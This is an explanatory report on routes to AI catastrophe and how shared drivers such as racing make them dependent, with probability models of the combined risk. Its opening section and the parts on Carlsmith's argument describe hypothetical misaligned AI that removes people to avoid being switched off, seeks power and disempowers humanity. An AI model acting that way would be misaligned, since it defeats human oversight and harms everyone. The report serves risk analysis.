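# Shared causes of AI catastrophe and how they link the separate routes to it

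## Four routes to AI catastrophe and the claim that any one suffices

An AI catastrophe is a civilisation-scale disaster in which advanced artificial intelligence plays an essential part. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, sets the minimum at ten million deaths. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set it at 100 million deaths or something of comparable moral weight. The second definition suits this report better because it can include outcomes that kill no one. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish three endpoints: human extinction, a collapse from which civilisation cannot recover, and permanent disempowerment, in which people survive, perhaps in comfort, but lose any real influence over civilisation's future.

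A route is a distinct causal path from advanced AI to one of these outcomes. Many arguments that catastrophe is likely rely on the premise that there are several routes and any one of them is enough, so blocking one leaves the others open. This is the disjunctive case for AI risk, and its strength depends on how the routes relate to one another.

### The four routes

**Misalignment** occurs when an AI system pursues goals its designers and users did not intend. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) retells the best-known story about it, which comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Engineers give an extremely capable system the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. The system gets rid of people because they might switch it off, which would mean fewer paperclips, and because their bodies contain useful raw material. A different goal could lead to the same outcome,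 since gathering resources and avoiding shutdown would help with almost any goal.

In **misuse**, people use AI to commit mass killing or seize power, and the AI does what they ask, so a system that reliably follows instructions offers no protection. In a scenario that Kasirzadeh sets in 2040, private laboratories with minimal expertise in synthetic biology use AI to develop more infectious and deadlier pathogens.

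**Multipolar conflict** is war or destructive rivalry among several states, companies or AI systems, which AI makes more likely or worse. Nuclear deterrence relies on each side's ability to strike back after an attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider a case in which AI-based intelligence tools let one state locate its rival's missile submarines. The rival fears losing its arsenal in a surprise attack, moves towards hair-trigger alert, and mistakes an ambiguous signal for the start of that attack. The same could happen if the tools don't work but the rival believes they do.

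**Gradual erosion**, also called gradual disempowerment after the 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment* by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, is the slow transfer of decisions and influence from people to AI until people cannot take them back. For example, a firm lets AI systems choose its suppliers and investments because its competitors do. Firms that insist on close human oversight are slower and lose business. As wages shrink, the state comes to depend on taxes from AI profits instead of its citizens' work, and has less reason to listen to its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and states serve people largely because they need people. For over a century, about 60% of American GDP has gone to pay for labour. Without that need, only voting and consumer choice are left to keep economies and states serving people, and both are weakening too.

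AI risks can also be divided in other ways. According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, the International AI Safety Report 2026 uses three headings: malicious use, malfunctions (including loss of control) and systemic risks. It has no separate heading for war. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) lists four sources of risk: malicious use, AI races, organisational risks and rogue AIs. This list mixes routes to catastrophe with their causes. A rogue AI can bring about a catastrophe directly, whereas a race does harm through what it leads to. For example, the paper describes a race that rushes people into handing decisions to AI and so leads to disempowerment. In the four-route scheme, that is gradual erosion, with racing as one of its causes. Keeping causes separate from routes matters because one cause may contribute to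 several routes.

### Sudden and slow catastrophe

Erosion also differs from the other routes in its timing. In Kasirzadeh's decisive hypothesis, an abrupt, large-scale event leads to extinction or to a decline from which humanity cannot recover. In the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions add up and weaken society's resilience until a trigger causes a collapse that it would not have caused alone.

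Decisive and accumulative catastrophes differ in mechanism as well as speed. In a decisive catastrophe, a single superintelligent system affects nearly every part of society at once, and nothing counteracts it. In an accumulative one, many AI systems cause local problems that spread along particular channels and compound. In Kasirzadeh's 2040 scenario, years of AI-driven manipulation, insecure devices, surveillance and job losses have already worn down public trust when a cyberattack takes out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, governments cannot coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

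Kasirzadeh frames the decisive hypothesis around superintelligence, but an engineered pandemic or a nuclear exchange would be just as abrupt. The distinction therefore separates misalignment (in its classic form), misuse and conflict from erosion. These categories overlap somewhat, since the 2040 scenario contains misuse and ends in war. That scenario also needs a trigger, whereas the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe does not. In that process, the economy may keep growing quickly while humans lose influence over it.

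Slow scenarios rely less on sudden jumps than stories about superintelligence do. But *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues, points out that such accounts share the assumption that technical progress in AI continues without interruption. A long halt in progress would undercut both slow and sudden scenarios.

### Every step, or any one of them

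Arguments about AI risk come in two logical forms. In a conjunctive argument, catastrophe requires several conditions to all hold, so it is at most as likely as the least likely condition. In a disjunctive argument, any one condition is enough, so catastrophe is at least as likely as the most likely condition. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives Joseph Carlsmith as its example of the conjunctive form and Nate Soares as its example of the disjunctive form.

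Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, deals with misalignment alone and asks whether six things will all come true by 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as research or strategy, and that make plans with an understanding of what power would do for those plans (65%).
2. There are strong incentives to build them (80%).
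3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and cause over $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity (40%).
6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential (95%).

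Each percentage assumes that all the earlier conditions have come true, so Carlsmith can multiply them to get a total probability of about 5%. (By May 2022 his estimate had risen to over 10%.) He regards the product as a lower bound because a catastrophe of this kind could happen without all six conditions. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, even without a strong incentive.

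Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2022 that the chance of AI ruin within present lifetimes is over 90%, because many things must all go right to avoid it. There has to be a workable plan for using AI to keep the world safe, and a leading organisation has to know of it and accept it. That organisation needs enough time, which probably means either a lead of several years or unusually cautious rivals. Governments must not wreck the attempt. Researchers have to see every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and their managers have to tell real solutions from fake ones under immense pressure. The team must not split up or leak what it knows.

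If survival requires A, B and C, then failure at any one of them is enough for catastrophe.

The 90% is an overall judgement that the list illustrates, since Soares attached no probabilities to the items. Every item concerns misalignment, so the disjunction lies entirely within one route. Soares deliberately left out misuse because he was fairly optimistic about what would remain once humanity had solved the other problems. He also conceded that the items are correlated. A world competent enough to solve one of these problems is more likely to solve the rest, so the chance of survival is higher than the product of the separate chances of success. He granted that no matter how long the list grew, his estimate of survival could not fall below the probability that he was wrong about human competence.

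By Soares's own account, some of the gap between 5% and 90% comes from the form of the argument. In Soares (2021), *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he observed that a forecaster who wants to seem reasonably uncertain will give each step roughly even odds. Six such steps yield about 1.5%, however likely the conclusion really is. The same method can also make survival look unlikely. Suppose survival needs twenty years of preparation, a fairly easy alignment problem (the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend) and a competent research culture. If these are given moderate-sounding probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, humanity's chance of survival is 22.5%.

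But when Soares put his own numbers into Carlsmith's six steps, he got 69%, so most of the disagreement is about AI and human institutions rather than the form of the argument. Carlsmith also replied well on form, saying that some arguments really are conjunctive and that the skill lies in dividing them into the right steps. If a hidden factor makes several steps true or false together, a good formulation states that factor as a separate premise. The same advice applies to a list of routes.

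### Five hypotheses and the word "independent"

In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's disjunctive argument, the alternatives are different routes to catastrophe. They oppose the view that a country should race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI at least as capable as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. Part of their reply is that AGI brings many separate dangers, and they set out five hypotheses.

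| Hypothesis | What happens | Route |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover through misaligned AGI | AGI with goals at odds with human values gathers power and disempowers humanity | Misalignment |
| Catastrophic misuse of aligned AGI | A group or individual uses obedient AGI to dominate the world | Misuse |
| Preventive war | A state attacks to stop a rival from getting AGI first | Multipolar conflict |
| Accumulative catastrophic risk | Repeated disruptions weaken society until it collapses | Mainly gradual erosion |
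| Gradual takeover by aligned AGI | Competition leads people to hand over power piece by piece | Gradual erosion |

The fourth row, Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, fits least well. It describes society losing its capacity to absorb shocks, which can happen even where people still make the decisions. It belongs with erosion because it is slow and no single actor causes it.

A complete technical solution to alignment, applied to every advanced system, would by itself remove only the danger in the first row, though people often hope it would end the danger altogether. Surviving the arrival of AGI would not guarantee safety either, since misuse or misalignment might still bring catastrophe later, with more powerful systems.

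Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call these risks independent because the hypotheses rest on substantially different assumptions, so someone who rejects one has little reason to reject the others. They add in a footnote that all five hypotheses presuppose large gains in AI capability. Sienicki and Sienicki are more cautious and say that routes need not be independent, mutually exclusive or equally likely.

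Two houses on the same flood plain can illustrate what independence would mean. The river floods in one year out of ten, and in those years each house has a 50% chance of flooding. Neither house floods in other years, so over the long run each floods in 5% of years. This 5% is a marginal probability, meaning that it averages over the years when the river floods and the years when it doesn't. A route's probability is also marginal, since it is the overall chance that the route ends in catastrophe, averaged over all the conditions the world might turn out to be in.

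Now the neighbour calls to say that her kitchen is under water. The river must have burst its banks, so the chance that the other house floods this year rises from 5% to 50%. This is a conditional probability, the probability of one event given another. Because one flood makes the other more probable, the two show positive dependence. If the houses were in separate valleys beside unrelated rivers, the call would not change the probability, and the floods would be independent. A levee that protected one house by diverting water onto the other could produce negative dependence, where one flood makes the other less probable.

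Suppose two houses stand by the same river, and water might enter one through the cellar and the other through the back door. Neither flood causes the other, and sealing the cellar does not protect the door, but the two floods are still strongly dependent because they come from the same river. So showing that two routes to AI catastrophe work by different mechanisms, or need different remedies, does not show that they are statistically independent.

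In a thousand years the first house floods about 50 times. A second house would add 47 or 48 years in which at least one house floods if it stood in another valley, but only 25 if it stood on the same plain. For AI, the obvious candidates for a shared cause like the river are racing, fast capability growth, opaque systems, pressure to delegate and weak institutions. If these conditions feed all four routes, how much do the other three add to the risk from the first?

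## What counts as a shared driver

A shared driver is a condition that changes the probability of two or more routes directly, not only by setting off another route. The river on the flood plain is one, since it can reach either house whether or not it reaches the other. An effect still counts as direct if it passes through intermediate steps, as long as none of them is itself a route. For example, if racing makes a company careless about security and a dangerous model leaks to terrorists, racing has directly raised the risk of misuse, because carelessness is not itself a route.

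Cheap gene synthesis doesn't meet the definition of a shared driver. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* says its cost halves about every 15 months, which helps anyone who wants to build a pathogen with AI. It affects multipolar conflict only indirectly, because a biological attack could start a war. Without an attack, cheap synthesis gives states no obvious extra reason to fight.

A driver may also make one route more likely and another less likely. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that some influential alignment techniques plausibly make misuse easier, so progress on alignment could lower the risk from misalignment and raise the risk from misuse. Such progress would still be a shared driver, but it would produce negative dependence between the two routes.

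### Chains, shared assumptions and overlapping labels

Two risks can rise and fall together without a shared driver. In a chain, one route sets off another, as when an AI-enabled cyberattack leads to war. A chain can be interrupted between the two events. If governments can quickly establish that criminals, not a rival state, shut down the power grid, the attack need not end in war. Routes linked only by a shared driver have no such intermediate step to interrupt, because neither passes through the other.

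A shared assumption links estimates of events without linking the events themselves. Suppose the same geologist surveys two gold mines on different continents, and investors don't know whether she tends to be optimistic. If the first mine turns out to be empty, they should expect less gold from the second, although nothing underground connects them. Uncertainty about how powerful AI can become links estimates of AI risk in the same way. Someone who learned that AI would never do much more than it does today would lower their estimates for all four routes.

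Assumptions about AI capability are hard to separate from drivers, because capability is also a condition in the world. Companies can build more capable systems sooner or later, which changes the risks, so the pace of capability growth can be a driver. Whether AI capability has a ceiling is an assumption, because people can discover the answer but cannot change it. The distinction matters a great deal to anyone looking for something to fix, but much less to someone who only wants the probability of at least one catastrophe, since an unknown ceiling makes the estimates dependent just as a shared driver does.

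Two risks can also be correlated because their labels cover some of the same events. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 AI risks. Assuming companies and governments carried on as usual, the experts gave "dangerous capabilities" a 21.5% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years, and "weapons and cyberattacks" a 21.0% chance. The threshold for catastrophe was fairly low, at a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. According to a footnote, an AI helping to make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both categories, so adding the two figures would count that event twice. This can explain the correlation without a common cause, and redrawing the categories would remove the overlap.

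### Screening off

In *The Direction of Time* (1956), the philosopher Hans Reichenbach held that if two events occur together more often than they would by chance, and neither causes the other, then they have a common cause that explains the correlation.

Reichenbach's example is a travelling theatre troupe whose leading lady and leading man usually eat together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) works through it with numbers. The restaurant's food is tainted on 10% of nights. Each actor has an 80% chance of falling ill on those nights and a 10% chance on others, so each is ill on 17% of nights overall. If their illnesses were independent, both would be ill on about 2.9% of nights, but both are actually ill on 7.3%.

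If the manager hears that the leading lady is ill, the chance that the leading man is ill too rises from 17% to about 43%. But if the manager already knows the food was tainted, the chance is 80% whether or not she is ill. Her illness is evidence about his only because it is evidence about the food. In Reichenbach's term, the food *screens off* one illness from the other.

For two events A and B with a common cause C, his conditions are:

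- P(A and B | C) = P(A | C) × P(B | C), and the same equation holds when C is absent
- P(A | C) > P(A | not C), and likewise for B

The equations express screening off, and the inequalities mean that C makes both events more likely. Together they entail that A and B are positively correlated. Here the routes take the place of the actors, and a driver takes the place of the food. Under the principle, someone who already knows the state of the driver learns nothing more about one route from news about another.

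When two routes to catastrophe share several drivers, they become independent only once the state of every shared driver is known. If racing and opacity both raise the risk of misalignment and misuse, someone who knows only how intense the race is can still learn about the risk of misalignment from a misuse disaster, because the disaster is some evidence of how opaque the systems are. Knowing only that there is a race also isn't enough, because a disaster would be evidence of how intense it is. So a correlation that remains after one driver is held fixed doesn't show that the driver is unimportant.

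Two routes to catastrophe can stay correlated even when all their shared drivers are known. This happens when one leads to the other, as when a cyberattack makes a war more likely. It also happens when their labels overlap, so that one event can count as both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of darts landing at random on a board with two overlapping circles. A dart that lands in one circle is more likely to have landed in the other because the circles share an area, and knowing more about the throw need not remove that correlation.

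Screening off is therefore useful for building a model of AI risk, because it defines what a set of drivers must explain. It's much less useful for finding the drivers, because there is no record of AI catastrophes like the theatre manager's records of hundreds of nights. Trends over time are a poor substitute. Sea levels in Venice and bread prices in London have both risen for centuries, and nobody thinks they share a cause. Many things about AI have also risen together over the past decade, but that alone is weak evidence that they share a cause.

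### Changing the driver

Even perfect records can't always show whether a factor is a shared driver. Weak institutions might make both a misuse disaster and a war more likely, or a misuse disaster might weaken institutions, which then makes war more likely. Weak institutions drive both routes only in the first case, but the statistical pattern is the same in both. Someone who already knows how weak the institutions are learns nothing more about the chance of war from whether the disaster happened.

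One can tell these cases apart with the interventionist test, which is to ask what would happen if someone changed the supposed driver and nothing else except what follows from that change. The probability of every route it is said to drive should then change. This should hold for each route even if the others are blocked, since otherwise the driver might affect one route only through another. In the case where the disaster comes first, strengthening institutions beforehand would not make the disaster less likely.

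The test also rules out factors that only indicate danger. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but forcing the mercury back up won't prevent the storm. AI benchmark scores are similar. Higher scores may well go with greater danger by several routes, because they track capability, but replacing an easy benchmark with a harder one lowers the scores without making anyone safer.

No one can run this experiment on the world, so the evidence has to come from mechanisms, smaller cases and expert judgement. Saeri and colleagues also asked their panel to imagine that governments and organisations made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" against AI risks. Expected severity fell for all 24 risks. The estimated chance of catastrophe fell by about 10 percentage points, to 7%, for competitive dynamics and by 8 points, to 9%, for misalignment. These results don't show that weak governance drives all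 24 risks, because the scenario was deliberately vague and the experts may have pictured a separate remedy for each risk, such as gene-synthesis screening for one and alignment research for another. A proper test of whether the risks share a driver would change only that driver.

### Risk factors, amplifiers and pathway functions

Several authors have looked for causes shared by different AI risks, under different names. The philosopher Toby Ord popularised the term *existential risk factor* in chapter 6 of *The Precipice* (2020). *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) restates it as a situation or event that may not be an existential risk itself but makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or leaves people less able to respond to one. Ord measures a factor by how much total existential risk would fall if the factor disappeared.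 He put existential risk over the next century at about one in six and guessed that removing the prospect of great-power war would reduce that risk by roughly a tenth, or more than one and a half percentage points.

This is a good way to set priorities, but it doesn't identify shared drivers. A condition that feeds only one route can be a large risk factor without being a shared driver. A condition that raises the risk from one route as much as it lowers the risk from another may leave the total unchanged, so Ord's measure would be near zero even though the condition links the two routes. AI itself can also be a risk factor. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen focus mostly on how existing AI could worsen dangers such as nuclear war by shifting power between states or corrupting the information people rely on.

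Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, come closer with their *risk amplifiers*, which they say operate independently of any particular AI capability or way of failing. They list race dynamics, accidents, indifference, collective action problems and unpredictability. Race dynamics fit the definition of a shared driver well, and Grey and Segerie trace separate paths from racing to misuse, to misalignment and to what they call systemic risks. Accidents don't fit, because they are events that haste or opacity can make more likely. In one of their examples, OpenAI accidentally flipped a sign in the code for a version of GPT-2, an early language model, and the training run produced a model trained to be as offensive as possible. Indifference, where a company knowingly accepts a danger to the public, may be partly a product of racing, as Grey and Segerie suggest. When one amplifier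 works through another, their shared effect should not be counted twice.

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) separates causes from harms most firmly. It states that risk factors "are distinct from risks" and lists seven technical and four societal factors that each contribute to many risks. The list includes racing, rapid progress, opacity, growing autonomy and lagging regulation in some form. It also includes the fact that AI systems can act on unintended goals. This is misalignment, which is itself a route to catastrophe, so the list does not fully separate causes from routes.

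*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* has no special term for a shared driver. Its section on connections between risks describes how they can "combine, trigger, and reinforce one another", which covers several different relations. In one example, a race leads a company to spend less on information security, one of its models leaks, and someone malicious gets hold of it. The race is a driver in this case. A cyberattack that makes war more likely is part of a chain, where one risk triggers another. In another example, an arms race produces powerful autonomous weapons, so a loss of control, if it happened, would kill more people. Here the race changes how bad a catastrophe would be, not how likely it is. The paper concludes that broad measures deserve more attention alongside narrow technical ones. This argument is strongest where a broad measure would weaken a driver, whereas a chain may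 need only one well-placed barrier.

Sienicki and Sienicki give the most explicit account of shared variables. They write the risk from each of four pathways as a function of several inputs, three of which appear in every function: the capability of AI systems (C), their external access (X), or how far they can act on the outside world, and the weakness of safeguards and governance (W). Each pathway also adds inputs of its own. The risk from misuse, for example, is f(C, X, M, W), where M is the severity of harmful human misuse.

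| Pathway | Inputs besides C, X and W |
|---|---|
| Autonomous misalignment | Autonomy, persistence, strategic competence, degree of misalignment |
| Misuse | Severity of harmful human misuse |
| Organisational failure | Organisational vulnerability |
| Competitive deployment | Deployment or competitive pressure |

Sienicki and Sienicki make a structural claim that the four pathways share inputs, but they give no probabilities. Their functions have no fitted coefficients, their scores are schematic, and their formula for combining the pathways is a placeholder.

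W covers evaluation, detection, containment, monitoring, intervention and governance. The safeguards that would catch a terrorist ordering DNA are not the ones that would contain a misaligned system, and a country could be good at one and bad at the other. If so, W combines several separate variables, and the problem of overlapping labels recurs among the causes. W is a shared driver only to the extent that a common factor, such as an underfunded regulator, weakens many safeguards together.

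Competitive pressure appears in only one function, but Sienicki and Sienicki also write that competition may weaken safeguards. It can therefore affect all four of their pathways through W, and a reader who looked only for repeated letters would miss that it is a shared driver. Neither war nor gradual erosion has its own function, and Sienicki and Sienicki say that gradual disempowerment need not involve the same combination of properties. The formulas alone therefore don't establish that capability, access and weak safeguards drive all four routes used in this report.

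### Great-power war, the AI race and cheap computing power

Great-power war is the standard example of a risk factor, but it could also kill billions of people by itself. *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor* (poppinfresh, 2022) distinguishes three possibilities. Tension between the powers can worsen other risks without any fighting. A war can itself be the catastrophe. A war can also weaken civilisation enough that a later disaster destroys it.

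Tension between states is a shared driver because it makes war more likely, can hurry states into building dangerous technology, and can stop them from cooperating against other threats. A catastrophic war that AI helps to bring about falls under the multipolar conflict route, and if it makes a later AI disaster possible, the two form a chain. A war that starts for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a border dispute, falls outside the four routes, but it could still act as a driver by pushing the combatants to rush AI into service or by crippling the institutions that oversee it.

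The author's estimate of a 1% to 2% chance of existential disaster from great-power war before 2100 does not cover everything that great-power rivalry contributes to the risk. It leaves out tension, whose effects were too uncertain to model. It isn't even clear that tension raises the risk, since it might speed up work on defences, and countries in a divided world might not all make the same mistake.

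The AI race is an easier case, since a race does harm only through what it leads to. Yet Saeri and colleagues, like *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, list it beside the other risks, and their panel gave "competitive dynamics" a 16.6% chance of catastrophic harm. According to the survey's definition, competition raises the risk that developers "release unsafe and error-prone systems". Any harm would come from those systems, and much of it would also belong under misalignment or dangerous capabilities. Adding the 16.6% to the estimates for the other risks would therefore count a cause and its effects as separate dangers.

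Racing probably also passes the interventionist test. If competition eased, developers would have more time to secure and test their models, firms would have less reason to hand decisions to AI, and states would have less reason to strike before a rival pulled ahead. The strength of each effect is still an empirical question.

Cheap computing power is harder to classify. More computation helps make AI systems more capable, as Grey and Segerie note, so a fall in its price could affect every route. If it did so only by making AI more capable, the price of chips would add no information about the risk once we knew how capable AI was, and listing both cheap computing and capability growth as drivers would count one influence twice.

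Cheaper computing also affects risk by changing who can build advanced AI. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* describes how development costs of hundreds of millions of dollars or more keep new firms out and concentrate power in a few companies. Cheaper computing would lower that barrier even if the best systems got no better. More groups could then train a dangerous model, including some that want to do harm, but a single company or government would find it harder to monopolise AI and use it to seize power. Deliberate harm by such groups and a seizure of power are both forms of misuse, so it is uncertain whether wider access would raise or lower the risk of misuse. Cheap computing is therefore best treated as a cause of faster capability growth that also has a separate, uncertain effect on risk through who can build advanced AI.

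## How dependence changes the chance of at least one catastrophe

A shared driver makes the routes it affects dependent on one another. This changes the union probability, the chance that at least one route ends in catastrophe, even if each route's own probability stays the same. Most of the arithmetic in this section uses an example of four routes, each with a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. The 10% is illustrative, since nobody has measured the real probabilities, and they surely differ from route to route.

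### The smallest and largest possible totals

Suppose there are 100 equally likely futures, and each of the four routes leads to catastrophe in ten of them. If all four lead to catastrophe in the same ten, the union probability is 10%, the lowest it can be, because misalignment alone leads to catastrophe in ten futures. If no two routes lead to catastrophe in the same future, the union probability rises to 40%. It can't go higher, because four routes with ten futures each can lead to catastrophe in at most 40.

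The same reasoning works for any number of routes with any probabilities:

largest of p1, …, pn ≤ P(at least one) ≤ p1 + … + pn

The upper limit, which is the sum of the routes' probabilities capped at 100%, is known as Boole's inequality. The two limits together are a case of the Fréchet inequalities, and they hold however the routes are related.

If the four routes are independent, the chance of escaping all of them is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 65.6%, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is 34.4%. This is much closer to the upper limit than to the lower one, because independent catastrophes occur together only by coincidence.

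In all three cases there are 40 catastrophes per 100 futures. Dependence changes only how often they occur in the same future. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore 40% divided by the average number of catastrophes in a future that has any. That average is 1 if the routes never coincide, about 1.16 if they are independent and 4 if they always coincide.

In chapter 6 of *The Precipice*, Toby Ord considers two risks, one of 10% and one of 20%. The chance that at least one occurs ranges from 20%, if the smaller occurs only when the larger does, to 30%, if they never occur together. If they are independent, it is 28%. Ord expects most pairs of existential risks to be positively correlated because they share causes and solutions. For example, a world war could raise many of them, and better global governance could lower many. Where two risks have no apparent connection, he suggests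 starting from the assumption that they are independent.

The relation between two risks also affects how much removing one of them lowers the total risk. If Ord's two risks are independent, removing the 20% risk cuts the total from 28% to 10%, a drop of 18 percentage points, while removing the 10% risk cuts it by only 8. Removing the larger risk therefore lowers the total by 2.25 times as much, although that risk is only twice as probable. If the smaller catastrophe occurs only alongside the larger, removing the smaller risk alone doesn't lower the total, because the larger catastrophe would have happened in those cases anyway.

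A route's probability here means the chance that it would end in catastrophe if no other route got there first. Some forecasters may instead give the chance that each route is the one that actually ends civilisation. Those outcomes exclude one another, because if a pandemic kills everyone in 2050, no war can follow in 2060. Their probabilities can therefore be added. With four independent routes at 10% on the first definition, all equally likely to come first, each would be the actual cause in about 8.6% of futures, and the total is again 34.4%. Anyone who combines other people's estimates needs to know which kind of probability each forecaster gave.

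### Two routes and their correlation

For two routes, the union probability follows exactly from their probabilities and the correlation between them. Adding p1 and p2 counts the futures in which both routes strike twice, so those futures have to come off once:

P(A or B) = p1 + p2 − P(A and B)

If the routes were independent, the overlap P(A and B) would be p1p2. The correlation, written ρ (the Greek letter rho), measures how far the real overlap exceeds that figure:

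ρ = [P(A and B) − p1p2] / √(p1(1 − p1)p2(1 − p2))

Solving this for the overlap and substituting it into the first equation gives:

P(A or B) = p1 + p2 − p1p2 − ρ√(p1(1 − p1)p2(1 − p2))

Suppose two routes each have a 10% chance of leading to catastrophe, with a correlation of 0.21 between them. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.01 − 0.21 × √(0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 0.171, or 17.1%. It would be 19% with no correlation and 10% with a correlation of 1.

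No one can measure ρ for AI catastrophes, but it can be measured in smaller systems. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Li, 2026) studied AI systems that first sort network traffic into broad categories and then identify the type of attack. The whole process fails if either stage does. Across six language models and two datasets, the correlation between failures at the two stages averaged about 0.30. If each stage fails 5% of the time, the chance of at least one failure is 8.3% at that correlation, compared with 9.75% under independence. The correlation also makes a double failure almost seven times as likely, so safeguards meant to back each other up would provide less protection if their failures were similarly correlated.

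Li also used a different model for each stage. The failures were about as strongly linked as before, so Li attributes the link to the traffic itself, some of which is hard for any model at either stage. Difficult traffic is a common cause of both kinds of failure, like the tainted food in Reichenbach's example. An earlier design had produced a nearly perfect correlation because the second stage's label was just another name for the first stage's, so any mistake about the first label was also counted as a mistake about the second.

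The size of a correlation can be misleading when events are rare or have unequal probabilities. If two routes to catastrophe each have a probability of 10%, their correlation can't be below about −0.11, which is its value when they never happen together. If one route has a probability of 10% and the other 1%, their correlation can't exceed about 0.30, even if the rarer one happens only in futures where the more common one does. So a correlation of 0.30 between two AI risks could mean a loose connection or complete dependence, depending on their probabilities.

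### A driver with two states

To calculate the chance that at least one of the four routes leads to catastrophe, we have to specify what makes the routes dependent. In the simplest common-cause model, a single driver, such as racing, is in either a good state or a bad one. For racing, the bad state could be an all-out race. Within each state, the routes are independent of one another.

| State of the driver | Chance of the state | Each route | At least one route |
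|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 25% | 34% | 81.0% |
| Good | 75% | 2% | 7.8% |
| Average over both | | 10% | 26.1% |

Each route still has an overall probability of 10%, since 0.25 × 34% + 0.75 × 2% = 10%. The figures in the last column come from multiplying the chances of escaping each route. In the bad state, for example, the chance of escaping all four is 0.66⁴, or 19%, which leaves an 81% chance of at least one catastrophe. Averaging over the two states gives about a 26% chance of at least one catastrophe, compared with 34.4% under independence.

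The probability that any two routes both end in catastrophe is 0.25 × 0.34² + 0.75 × 0.02² = 0.0292, compared with 0.01 if they were independent. Dividing the difference, 0.0192, by the variance of each route's outcome, 0.09, gives a correlation of about 0.21. Someone who learned that one route was going to end in catastrophe would raise their estimate for any other from 10% to 29%, because the driver would then be 85% likely to be in its bad state.

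The union probability falls because, when the driver is bad, routes often strike in futures that another route has already ruined, while futures with a good driver are correspondingly safer. Whatever the particular numbers, the union probability can't be higher than it would be under full independence, as long as the driver affects all the routes in the same direction and the routes are independent within each state. The model can also include more drivers. With five drivers, each either good or bad, the calculation would average over 32 combined states instead of two.

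Each extra route also adds less than it would if the routes were independent. The chance of at least one catastrophe rises from 10% with one route to 17.1% with two, 22.2% with three and 26.1% with four. With independent routes, it would rise to 19%, 27.1% and 34.4%. The other three routes therefore add about 16 percentage points instead of 24.

In a more extreme version, the driver nearly decides the outcome. It has a 10% chance of being bad, in which case each route has a 91% chance of leading to catastrophe, compared with 1% in the good state. Each route still averages 10%, but the correlation between any two is about 0.81. The union probability is about 13.5%, so the last three routes together add only 3.5 points. Most of the risk comes from the driver turning out bad, and the number of routes makes little difference.

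If the routes can lead to catastrophe only when the shared driver is in its bad state, the chance of at least one catastrophe cannot exceed the chance of that state. Suppose the bad state has a 25% chance, and each route then has an independent 40% chance of causing a catastrophe. Four routes give a total chance of about 22%, and twenty give almost exactly 25%. Soares conceded that a limit of this kind applies to his own list.

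### A shock that sets off every route

In the common-cause model, a bad driver makes each route more likely to lead to catastrophe, but each still might not. A sudden shock, such as a leap in AI capability that makes every safeguard obsolete, could instead trigger all the routes at once. Suppose such a shock has a 5% chance of happening and always triggers all four. For each route's total chance to be 10%, it must also have a separate chance of about 5.3% of leading to catastrophe when there is no shock.

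The chance of avoiding every catastrophe is the chance of no shock times the chance of then avoiding each route, or 0.95 × 0.947⁴ ≈ 76.5%. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore about 23.5%. Half of each route's probability comes from the shared shock, but the total is only about a third lower than it would be if the routes were independent, because the other halves still accumulate across the routes.

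| How the four routes are related | Correlation between any two | Average strikes per ruined future | Union probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always strike together | 1 | 4 | 10% |
| Extreme common cause | 0.81 | 2.95 | 13.5% |
| Shared shock | 0.47 | 1.70 | 23.5% |
| Moderate common cause | 0.21 | 1.53 | 26.1% |
| Independent | 0 | 1.16 | 34.4% |
| Never strike together | −0.11 | 1 | 40% |

### Fixed probabilities and changing ones

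In every row of this table, each route has a probability of 10%. Dependence lowers the chance of at least one catastrophe only while those probabilities stay fixed, and a shared driver can change them all at once.

If people learn that the driver in the moderate common-cause model is in its bad state, each route's probability rises to 34% and the union probability rises from 26% to 81%. The risk has roughly tripled, yet the routes are now independent, because they were correlated only through uncertainty about the driver's state.

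Or suppose that nobody knows the driver's state, but the chance that it is bad rises from 25% to 50%, perhaps because relations between two leading AI powers break down. Each route's probability nearly doubles, to 18%, and the chance of at least one catastrophe rises to about 44%, even though the correlation between any two routes falls slightly, from 0.21 to 0.17.

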